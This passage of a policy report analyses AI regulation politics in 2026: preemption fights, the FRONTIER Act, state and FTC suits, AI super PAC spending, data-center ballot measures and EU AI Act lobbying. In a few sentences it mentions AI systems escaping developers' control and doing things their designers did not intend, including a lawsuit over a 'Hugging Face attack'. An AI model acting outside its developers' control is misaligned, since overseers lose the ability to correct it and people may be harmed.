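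Federal preemption of state AI laws was awkward for Republicans because their own states were regulating technology too. Whittaker, in *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, called it the party's biggest internal divide on technology, with governors defending their laws against the White House. Even a governor who thinks AI companies are overregulated may dislike being overruled by the federal government. This divide helps explain why a well-funded industry with a sympathetic president could not get the votes.

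### What an executive order can do

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and funding restrictions. According to Broadband Breakfast, it told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge such laws in court. States whose AI rules the administration considered "onerous" would also lose access to some of the money left over from a federal broadband program.

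The threat to funding could work even if the federal government never won a case. Suppose a state expects $200 million in broadband money and its AI law is worth $50 million a year to its residents. Its legislators might suspend the law for a year to secure the money, even though a court might eventually have ruled the funding condition illegal.

The order has had modest results, and SB 53 remains in force. The Justice Department joined the litigation over Colorado's law but got no ruling before the state replaced it. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement saying that federal rules implicitly override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has argued throughout that the administration lacks the authority to do this. Courts will decide whether it does, and a policy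 statement does not bind them.

The Washington Legal Foundation, which usually sides with business, concluded that overriding state AI laws would require a bipartisan compromise (WLF, 2026). Two members of the House had just proposed one.

### A broad override becomes a narrow one

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and pay licensed outside bodies to check their safety measures. It would authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models, up from the current $15 million. State attorneys general could help enforce the law.

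In return, states could not specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people used them. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that its text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also found that the draft could preempt all three laws, so the Washington Examiner's report that the Illinois law would survive is probably wrong.

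People who rarely agree with each other criticized the draft. NetChoice, the technology trade association, said the draft's audits could expose trade secrets. The presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union called the draft a giveaway to the industry, and the conservative congressman Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The Institute for Law & AI considered the draft the best federal attempt so far, but recommended against passing it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

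Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would preempt new state duties for developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. It would probably spare a California law on disclosing training data, which the June draft would have overridden. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 90 days at a time, and the developer could appeal to a court. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds, which would prevent improvised interventions like the one over Mythos. Losing control of a model would count as an incident even if nobody got hurt. Breaking the rules on transparency or outside checks could cost up to $1 million per violation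 per day, and defying a suspension order could cost up to ten times as much.

Here the pressure made a bill stronger. The sponsors said they had used the seven weeks of feedback to narrow preemption and sharpen the auditing rules. In *What They're Saying*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, several groups that had criticized the draft praised the new bill. One of the new bill's sponsors, Scott Peters, had opposed SB 1047.

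Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the new bill still preempted states and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. A nonprofit that works on AI auditing wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Officials would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but agencies often miss such deadlines. The summary of the new bill no longer mentioned a three-year limit, so the bill's narrower preemption might last longer.

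The bill went to committee on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as still pending there.

### Congress after the November elections

The Democrats' victory changed the terms of this bargain. In a new summary on November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption", meaning the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. If the federal law required incident reports within 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but a state could not allow 30 days. Someone would have to decide harder cases, such as whether a state law with a shorter deadline but smaller fines was more protective than the federal one.

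If federal law set only a floor, states could still add stricter requirements, so companies wouldn't get the single set of rules they most want from preemption. They would have less reason to support the bill, and the Republicans who backed it to help them might too.

Democrats are planning many other AI bills for January, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate, has made it a priority to protect consumers from the energy costs of data centers. Trahan wants independent tests of leading models and clearer liability for companies whose AI causes harm. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to police AI companies. Schumer's priority is easier to campaign on than safety testing because voters see their electricity bills every month.

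*Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) reported that these bills will face strong opposition from the Trump administration. If Democrats gained seven Senate seats and lost none, they would hold 54. They would need at least six Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto would take at least 13 Republicans, along with two-thirds of the House. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, nonetheless told Reuters that legislation was much more likely than people expected. He said a crisis could win over enough Republicans, or Democrats could add AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass every year. Supporters of preemption tried to add it to the defense bill in 2025 and failed, even with the president's support.

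Committees can act without the president's signature. Lofgren, who also opposed SB 1047, hopes to chair the House Science Committee. In October 2026 she and other senior Democrats asked five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to report cases in which their AI had done things its designers did not intend. From January, Democratic committee leaders could back such requests with subpoenas. Senator Ruben Gallego has also asked Senate leaders to set up a bipartisan committee on AI (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*).

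### Lawsuits under existing laws

State attorneys general can act against AI companies without waiting for Congress. Every state already has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, and these laws apply to chatbots as they do to other products. If a company advertises a chatbot as safe for children while its own tests show otherwise, the state can sue for deception without a statute on AI.

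Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on October 14, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

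The FTC is using similar federal powers. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. So the agency that wants to override some state AI laws is also investigating the companies those laws cover. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive act, but it can obtain an order that governs the company's conduct for 20 years and seek fines if the company breaks it.

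Both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act would preserve laws that apply to all businesses, so these cases could continue even if Congress overrode the states' frontier laws. But a lawsuit usually comes after the damage. A deception case also depends partly on what the company promised, so a company that made no safety claims would be harder to sue than one that made many. This could discourage companies from publishing more than the law requires.

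California is trying to apply existing law to a loss of control of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the state wins, a court may effectively require OpenAI to take the kind of reasonable care that SB 1047 would have required of every large developer two years earlier.

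## Can organized money defeat public opinion on AI?

Voters choose most of the officials who could sue or regulate AI companies. In 2026, political groups backed by AI companies, their executives and their investors spent about $79 million on congressional races, while most Americans told pollsters they wanted more regulation of AI.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business tends to get its way despite such opinions when few voters are paying attention. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. In a hostile takeover, one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Many workers can lose their jobs as a result, but few voters follow the rules on takeovers. Culpepper found that managers usually got the rules they wanted, relying less on campaign donations than on lobbying and on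 legislators' deference to their expertise. Executive pay is also a technical subject, but it angers voters, so politicians sometimes act on it over managers' objections.

Business influence depends on salience, meaning how much attention voters pay to an issue and how much it affects their political choices. Business has its greatest advantage in "quiet politics", when salience is low. When salience rises, a politician can win votes by opposing business, and expertise counts for less.

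For AI, the theory predicts that companies will do well on questions such as which incidents they must report. This fits what happened to SB 53, where amendments that few Californians followed removed the audits and most of the maximum fine. Companies should do worse when voters can see what is at stake, as with a data center next to their town. The theory also implies that election advertising is risky for an industry, because it can draw attention to an issue the industry would rather keep quiet.

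### Two networks of AI money

The largest network of AI super PACs, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in announced backing. It favors light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. The network supports Democrats through one arm, Think Big, and Republicans through another, American Mission.

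Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, which opposes freezing state laws without adequate federal ones, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred its money from going to elections. But the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to one of Public First's super PACs that spring, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Even if none of that came from Anthropic, a restricted gift can free other donations for campaigns. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

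The networks disagree less than their rivalry suggests. Both accept some guardrails and want to protect children online, and their main dispute is over preemption.

Estimates of Leading the Future's funds vary. By April, the network said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In June, Michigan Public reported a figure of more than $75 million for Leading the Future.

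The $79 million spending figure comes from *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026), which used federal filings as of November 3. It covers 68 House and Senate seats and includes both sides of the regulation debate, so it doesn't measure how much the industry spent against regulation. By late June, groups that favored more safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents $22 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). White's total also excludes state races, such as the one for governor of Florida, where Leading the Future helped fund a group supporting Byron Donalds.

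### The example of cryptocurrency

Leading the Future had a model in the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs, which spent about $133 million in 2024. That included $40 million on the Senate race in Ohio, where they opposed the Democrat Sherrod Brown. Brown lost, and Fairshake, the largest of these super PACs, took credit. Fortune (2024) noted that the industry's ads in major races avoided mentioning cryptocurrency. Sledge describes the strategy as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who want unwelcome rules, and rewarding allies in both parties.

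The next year, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, a digital currency law that the industry wanted, with votes from both parties. Fear of Fairshake may have helped the bill pass, but so did a president who favored the industry.

A super PAC can influence many more politicians than it can afford to attack. Suppose it has $40 million and spends $10 million against each of four candidates. It could attack every member of Congress who publicly supports a testing law if there were only four, but just 4% of them if there were 100. Each member would be safer if others spoke up first, so legislators face a collective action problem too.

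Leading the Future also borrowed the tactic of running ads that don't name the industry behind them. Before a March primary in Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad calling the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The ad mentioned investing in technology to "defeat China" but never explicitly mentioned AI (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Gober won the nomination. In Illinois the same month, AI and cryptocurrency groups spent nearly $20 million on Democratic primaries and mostly lost (Brown, 2026).

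### The campaign against Alex Bores

The most expensive AI fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly, was the top target of Leading the Future. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who got 39% of the vote.

Reports of the spending differ mainly because they count different groups.

| Source | What it counts | Total |
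|---|---|---|
| Rogelberg, June 26 | $8 million from Leading the Future against Bores and $19 million from all pro-safety super PACs for him | $27 million |
| Sledge, October 29 | Only the Leading the Future and Public First networks | $21.3 million |
| Stan, November 5 | More than $8.1 million from Leading the Future and about $15 million from Public First | About $23 million |

The last two counts cover the same networks, so the gap of nearly $2 million between them may come from how each treated affiliated groups. None of the totals includes the $10 million that former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave in support of Lasher.

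Leading the Future probably didn't decide the result, since Lasher was already the favorite. Its attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and ended up within a few thousand votes of winning, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Calvin attributed the rise to a backlash. But pro-safety groups spent more than twice as much on Bores as Leading the Future spent against him, so the pro-safety ads could also explain his rise.

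Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", which is the risk Culpepper's theory implies. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centers, and he said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either AI company. If Leading the Future wanted an opponent of regulation in the seat, its spending did not achieve that.

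The spending may also have been meant to influence other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to them. Those who push for AI rules without the industry's input can expect an attack, and they can infer from Public First's spending that they can also expect help. Whether the signal worked depends on what other politicians did afterward, not on who won in Manhattan.

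### The general election

AI super PACs spent far less after the primaries. In an analysis published five days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races by October 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and about $10 million by the end, mostly in safe seats.

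Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign money, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised the data center buildout. The super PACs may also have thought the money would do little good. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have no effect, on average, on which candidate people choose in a general election. They found larger effects in primaries, where voters can't follow their party.

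The largest AI spending on a competitive general election race was in South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, according to Stan. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), published the morning after the election, put AI spending for Graham at nearly $4.1 million, including her primary runoff. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

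The results of other races in White's count suggest that voters did not punish candidates for taking the industry's money.

| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, Senate | Over $1 million from the conservative Alliance for a Better Future for the Republican, Mike Rogers | Abdul El-Sayed, Democrat |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for the Republican, Laurie Buckhout, in her primary, then $612,000 from a pro-regulation group against her | Don Davis, Democrat |
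| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against the Republican, Gabe Evans | Manny Rutinel, Democrat |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for the Republican, Rhett Marques, in his primary | Shomari Figures, Democrat |

Democrats won all four, and in Alabama the defeated Republican had received help from the camp that wants more regulation. Party affiliation explains these results better than the issue of AI does.

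The national swing was large enough to defeat many Republicans even without AI as an issue. In Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), a poll of registered voters published on September 29, 51% wanted Democrats to win the House, 39% wanted Republicans to, and only 34% approved of President Trump's performance. The Republican senator in Kansas also lost, and AI groups had spent just $81,000 on him.

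A candidate can also lose even though money helped. If Graham lost by two points while similar Republicans without AI money lost by five, the spending might have gained her three points. Measuring the effect would require this kind of comparison, which a count of wins and losses can't provide.

Win rates can also make money look more powerful than it is. Fairshake said it had supported the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Fairshake also failed to stop Brown from returning to the Senate, despite $64 million in industry spending on the race. These losses weaken the strategy that AI companies had copied from Fairshake, because the threat of spending works only while politicians believe it. Altman had already said in October that AI money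 in politics was clearly not working.

### What voters decided about data centers

On the same day, voters decided directly on data centers, which the industry wanted. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports 41 local measures. Voters approved 27 that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have supported or made way for them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of large industrial projects.

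Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) counted 47 measures. The side favoring restrictions won 46 of them and took 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes. Both counts include 21 measures in Ohio, so the difference between them must come from other states.

The measures would do different things. Four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned them outright, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, overturned the rezoning of about 546 acres with roughly 80% of the vote, although the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed. Seven measures in Maine were moratoriums. A measure in Wisconsin requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Ten of the measures in Lundry's count were only advisory.

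These results fit Culpepper's theory well. A data center is visible, the question on the ballot was simple, and the industry's lobbyists could not settle it in a meeting. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Residents had therefore overcome some of the obstacles Olson described, probably because each had much more at stake than $20 and could organize with neighbors.

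The places that voted were not a random sample, since people are more likely to petition against a data center where many already oppose it. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which big majorities nationwide opposed having a data center built in their community.

It is less clear that people were voting against AI. Lundry calls it an affordability election in which data centers were the part voters could see. An organizer in Florida told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills almost every time. If bills and water were the whole problem, a company could solve it by paying for its own power plant and recycling its water, and AI development could continue as fast as before.

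Other evidence suggests that people had further concerns. Trump's proposed "data center dividend" appears to have backfired, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026). People may refuse a payment because they don't trust that it will continue. But at an event that Mills covered, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that focus group participants also called data centers "soulless" and worried about surveillance. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said at the same event that broader anxieties about AI influenced how people saw data centers.

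Local bans are a blunt way to steer AI. They may slow development if enough places adopt them, but a company can often build elsewhere, and a ban doesn't require anyone to test a model.

### Wanting a rule and voting for one

Support for regulating AI is broad. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Among Republicans, 61% wanted more. Democratic pollsters run Navigator, which conducted the survey in October. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported on October 2 that 74% of voters in a Harris poll for a Harvard research center wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

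Support for regulating AI depends partly on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026) found that 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies, 20 points more than the share who wanted "more regulation" in Navigator's survey. Differences between the samples may explain some of the gap, but "safety standards" probably also sounds better to people who dislike bureaucracy.

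Quinnipiac's September 29 poll came closer to asking about votes, and 71% of respondents preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. But people can prefer such a candidate and still vote for the other one because of abortion, taxes or party loyalty. The CBS exit polls show this happening with data centers, since most Republicans opposed having one in their area but still mostly voted for Republican candidates.

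The polls on how much AI mattered to voters are compatible, though their results look different. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that a majority of voters told exit pollsters data centers were a top issue, and CBS described them as a major factor for over half of voters. Buchanan said AI was the bottom option in his post-election polling, with 1% saying it drove their vote. A voter can rate data centers, prices and health care as major factors but name only prices when asked for one. A voter concerned about data centers also might not choose "AI" as an answer.

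Other polls suggest that people were starting to care more about AI, but from a low level. Rogelberg cites a survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. In Quinnipiac's September 29 poll, 29% saw no difference between the parties on AI or had no opinion, the largest share for any of the seven issues it asked about.

If 1% of voters switched from one candidate to the other because of AI, the margin would change by two points, which can matter in a close race. But Buchanan's 1% includes people who would have voted the same way anyway.

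### Fear and access

Money could still defeat public opinion without changing many votes if it discouraged candidates from talking about AI. Wilkins's *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists* includes the comment that "in a lot of cases it is going to be easier to say nothing". Silence leaves little evidence, and the politicians who kept talking about AI are the ones the money did not deter.

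If Leading the Future meant the campaign against Bores as a warning, however, many politicians ignored it. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia kept campaigning on AI safety after the White House pressed him to drop a transparency bill, and won his race for the state Senate. Sherrod Brown made data centers central to his campaign even though the super PACs had helped defeat him two years earlier. Congressional Democrats are also preparing many AI bills for January.

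Spending in safe seats may have bought access to legislators. In an experiment published in 2016, Kalla and Broockman had a political group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings with its local members. When the request revealed that those attending were donors, senior officials were three to four times more likely to make themselves available. The experiment concerned donors to campaigns, and super PACs are not allowed to donate to campaigns. It also measured access to officials, not how legislators voted. But it offers a reason to spend money on a candidate who is certain to win.

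Access is most useful in quiet politics. The bills planned for January will contain thresholds, deadlines and definitions that few voters will hear about. A member of Congress can support independent testing in a speech while accepting a weaker definition of "independent" in committee. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election, enough for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores.

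## Did industry pressure weaken the European Union's AI Act?

The European Union has no super PACs, so companies that want to change its laws rely mostly on meetings with officials and national governments. Culpepper's theory predicts that business will do well in this kind of quiet politics. Industry pressure probably weakened the AI Act in several places. But the Act still gives regulators much stronger powers over frontier developers than California's SB 53 does, and the clearest gains went to European companies rather than American ones.

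### What the Act requires

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. High-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, are legal but must meet requirements such as data quality and human oversight. Chatbots must tell people they are talking to a machine, and most other uses face no new rules.

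The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risks" must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such risks.

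### Three governments change their minds

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must then agree on a text. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. In June 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, Parliament voted to add some. These would have required every developer of a "foundation model", as they were then called, to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and democracy, with help from independent experts. Spain, which chaired the Council, preferred to apply stricter rules only to the most powerful models.

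US companies wanted the law to focus on businesses that use models rather than those that make them. The heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft traveled to Europe to make their case, and Google's Sundar Pichai met three commissioners in one day, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

The decisive push came from inside Europe. On November 9, France, Germany and Italy suddenly turned against binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended that day's meeting two hours early (Tech Policy Press, *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*). In a joint paper, the three governments proposed codes of conduct with no penalties at first (Euractiv, 2023). Under their plan, the law would have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model behind it (Fortune, 2023).

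France and Germany argued that strict rules would hurt home-grown companies. Mistral's co-founder Cédric O, a former French minister close to President Macron, led its lobbying, and the German company Aleph Alpha had funding from SAP and Bosch. Mistral was also negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, so looser rules for a European company could also benefit a large American one.

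Amnesty International objected to the three governments' position, and AI experts wrote to the German government to warn against self-regulation. In December, after 36 hours of talks, negotiators agreed on binding rules backed by fines, which the three governments had opposed. But only developers of models with systemic risk would have to assess and reduce that risk, and negotiators dropped Parliament's references to independent experts. Mistral's models were then far below the computing threshold for systemic risk.

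The governments changed position soon after their own companies lobbied them, which is good evidence of influence. It does not meet the test for capture, which also requires showing that the public would have been better off with Parliament's text. Spain had proposed separate tiers before the reversal, and there are sensible reasons to impose fewer requirements on small models than on large ones.

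### Writing the code of practice

The Act doesn't explain in detail how a developer should assess systemic risk. The Commission's AI Office therefore asked independent experts to write a code of practice, and nearly 1,000 participants gave comments. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, but signing it is voluntary and doesn't guarantee that regulators will find them compliant.

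The first draft of the code, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers must assess. By the third draft, in March 2025, assessing that risk was optional. Meta called the code's requirements unworkable, Google criticized outside testing, and the US government wrote to the Commission in April to oppose the code. Civic groups wanted mandatory outside testing and stronger protection of fundamental rights.

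The drafting process favored the developers in one respect, because they had their own workshops with the experts in charge. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages from early on", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. Developers know whether a test is feasible, which is a practical reason to hold such workshops, but civic groups had no equivalent chance to answer what the companies said there.

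The final code appeared in July 2025. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories must also consider whether their models create other systemic risks, including to fundamental rights. They need outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

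OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it must find another way to show that it does. The mostly positive response could mean that the code was weak, or that it resembled what the companies already did. Either way, the final text kept outside evaluation, which California dropped from SB 53 that summer.

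### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2025, more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause of the Act. American technology companies, through their trade associations, had also called for a delay. In November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. More than 100 civic groups opposed the Commission's wider plan to loosen digital rules.

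German Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the EU's rules a "corset" and wanted them cut further for industrial AI. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported that his Social Democrat coalition partners sent their European lawmakers a letter marked "VERY URGENT" urging them to resist. Talks between Parliament and the Council broke down that week, but the two sides reached a deal in May 2026. Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)).

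The table compares the Act before the amendments with the Commission's proposal and the final *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Rule | Before | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stand-alone high-risk systems**, such as hiring software | Apply from August 2, 2026 | Apply once support is ready, by December 2, 2027 at the latest | Apply from December 2, 2027 |
| **High-risk AI in products**, such as medical devices | Apply from August 2, 2027 | Apply once support is ready, by August 2, 2028 at the latest | Apply from August 2, 2028 |
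| **Machine-readable marks on AI content**, for systems already on sale | Required from August 2, 2026 | Six-month grace period | Required from December 2, 2026 |
| **Staff knowledge of AI** | Companies must ensure it | Governments encourage it | Companies must support it |
| **Registering systems that a developer considers exempt from the high-risk rules** | Required | No longer required | Required, with fewer details |
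| **Apps that create sexual images of real people without consent** | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from December 2, 2026 |

The law also gave national governments another year, until August 2027, to set up "sandboxes" where companies can test AI under supervision. It extended simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines to somewhat larger companies. A component that only improves a product's convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people or property.

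Merz got part of what he wanted. The Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to machinery, although the Commission must write comparable ones into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. Medical devices, toys and lifts stay under the Act, but the Commission can waive duties that other laws already cover.

The ban on "nudifier" apps covers realistic images, video and audio of identifiable people, and a similar ban covers child sexual abuse material. A developer breaks the law if it sells a system intended to produce such material, or if its system foreseeably and repeatedly produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Someone who uses an AI system to produce such material also breaks the law, unless they produce it by accident.

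Parliament and the Council therefore made the Commission's proposal stricter in several ways. They also expanded the AI Office's supervision of applications that developers build on their own models, and of AI within very large online platforms and search engines. The office can impose daily penalties on companies that ignore its orders.

The delay also permanently exempts some products from the high-risk rules. These rules generally don't apply to a system that went on sale before they start, unless its design later changes significantly. Suppose a company begins selling hiring software in November 2027. Under the old timetable, it would have had to comply from the first day. Now it may never have to, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Many companies will lose this exemption because they update their software often, and systems meant for public authorities must comply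 by August 2030 anyway.

### Why did the EU delay?

The official reason is that the technical standards were late. These standards would tell a company, for example, how to check hiring software for bias, and a company that followed them would be presumed to comply. National governments were late as well. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission about their contact point for enforcement, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

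These problems were real, but they don't explain everything in the Omnibus. The Commission first proposed starting the rules once standards and guidance were available. If the standards and guidance had been ready in December 2026, the rules for hiring software would have started about six months later. The final law instead gives companies certainty by fixing the start dates, but it uses the latest dates in the proposal, which apply even if the standards arrive early. Late standards also didn't require the EU to soften the duty on staff knowledge or treat machinery differently.

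Pressure from the US government is another possible cause. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance criticized excessive AI regulation at a summit in Paris, and that August President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules harmed American companies. But the Omnibus did not delay the rules that fall most heavily on American AI developers, those for general-purpose models. If US threats had been the main cause, one would expect those rules to be the ones delayed. The threats may still have made a general loosening more attractive.

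Fear of losing competitiveness fits the pattern better, because the high-risk rules affect many European manufacturers, banks and employers. In September 2025 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report had warned that Europe was falling behind, called for a pause in the high-risk rules. That month the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, still opposed a delay but stressed that standards had to be ready (MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). Two months later, the Commission proposed a delay. Structural power may therefore have contributed to it.

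Industry also lobbied heavily. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million in 2025 to influence EU technology rules, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. Corporate Europe Observatory calculated that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. A count partway through that year had put the share at 86%, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*.

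These figures show who had access, but not what that access achieved. Companies report their own spending to the EU's lobbying register, usually as a range covering all subjects. A count of meetings weights a short courtesy call the same as a long discussion of a draft, and does not distinguish companies that want stricter rules from those that want none. The Commission's records also leave out meetings in national capitals. Mistral's most important conversations in 2023 were probably in Paris, so they would not have affected the 78% figure.

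The most likely explanation is that late standards gave the EU a good reason for some delay, while worries about competitiveness and pressure from European industry made it longer and added changes unrelated to standards. These causes overlap because company employees and consultants help write the standards, but that doesn't mean they delayed the work on purpose.

### Too much or too little?

Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that digital-rights groups say the EU's deregulation goes too far, while many companies say it is too slow and complicated. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk AI, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that Brussels mainly bought itself more time. White & Case advises companies in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force,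 amending the AI Act* that the extension does not materially reduce the work they must do.

Raposo is mostly right about the requirements, which will be much the same in 2028 as legislators intended in 2024. But for someone rejected by a biased hiring system in 2027, when the requirements take effect matters more than their wording. The two complaints are compatible, because the requirements can stay largely intact and still take effect too late for people who need protection sooner.

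### Can the AI Office enforce the rules?

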